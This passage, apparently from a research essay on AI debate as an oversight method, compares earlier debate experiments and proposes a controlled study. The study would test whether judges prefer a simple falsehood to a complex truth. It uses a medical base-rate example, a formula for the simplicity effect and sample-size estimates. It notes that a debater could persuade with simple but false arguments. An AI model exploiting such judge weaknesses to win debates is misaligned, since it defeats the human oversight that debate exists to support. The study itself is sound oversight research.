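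A debate judge could treat an honest opponent's objections the same way, looking for reasons to dismiss them instead of weighing them. If the organizer can hide which answer the AI system gave on its own, the judge has less reason to favour that answer. Hiding it is easy in an experiment but much harder when someone is already using the system's answer.

### What the experiments varied

The results are hard to combine because the researchers changed different things. The table compares the experiments with debates described in most detail above.

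| Experiment | Questions | What differed between conditions | Was one side's case simpler? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and colleagues | Physics puzzles | The rules of debate | Not controlled |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | The style of one side | Jargon and length made one side more complex |
| Carro and colleagues | Unfamiliar science | Debate, consultancy or group discussion | The two statements were similar in length and detail |
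| Recchia and colleagues, preliminary experiment | Law, surgery and translation | Whether people also read a one-turn debate | Not controlled |

None of these experiments set a simple falsehood against a complex truth while keeping the evidence the same. Carro and colleagues nearly ruled out this comparison by deliberately making the two statements similar in length and detail. The evidence often stayed the same in the detective debates, but none of the styles made an argument simpler.

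The physics puzzles probably included some simple falsehoods and complex truths. But without a comparison in which the truth was simple, we can't tell how much of the judges' difficulty came from the truth being complex.

### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would need a simple and a complex case for each of the two answers to a question. All four cases would use the same facts, and the judge would see a list of those facts throughout. For the medical test, the cases could look like this.

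| Answer | Simple case | Complex case |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (true) | Of about 98 people in 1,000 who test positive, only 9 are ill. | Multiply how common the disease is by the detection rate, do the same for healthy people and false alarms, then apply Bayes' rule. |
| 90% (false) | The test catches nine in ten ill people, so a positive result is about 90% certain. | Ill people test positive ten times as often as healthy people, so the odds of illness are ten to one, or about 90%. |

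Researchers would assign judges at random to one of the four possible pairings of a true case with a false one. The effect of simplicity, *S*, would be half the difference between the two pairings in which only one side is simple:

$$S=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{right}\mid\text{simple truth, complex falsehood})-P(\text{right}\mid\text{complex truth, simple falsehood})\big]$$

If *S* is positive, judges favour the simpler case, but they may still usually reach the right verdict. The claim that a simple falsehood beats a complex truth also requires judges to be right less than half the time when the truth is complex and the falsehood simple.

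The experiment should also separate the effect of simplicity from the effect of first guesses. People who aren't judges could first answer each question without seeing any arguments. The researchers would then choose some questions that most of these people get wrong and some that most get right. If judges reject complex true answers only when most people's first guess is wrong, then intuitive plausibility is the main problem, and shortening the honest debater's case might not solve it.

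The debaters should write new rebuttals for the case they face, since an honest debater would answer a simple falsehood differently from a complicated one. Some judges could read the debate without rebuttals, which would show how much of any advantage the rebuttals remove. The researchers should vary the speaking order within each question and use every debate they produce, not only those that sway an AI judge.

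To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift as large as the one in the detective debates, the experiment would need about 130 judges in each of the two pairings that define *S*. For a shift half that size, it would need more than 500 in each. It would also need dozens of questions, because with only four, one unusually tempting suspect could change the result.
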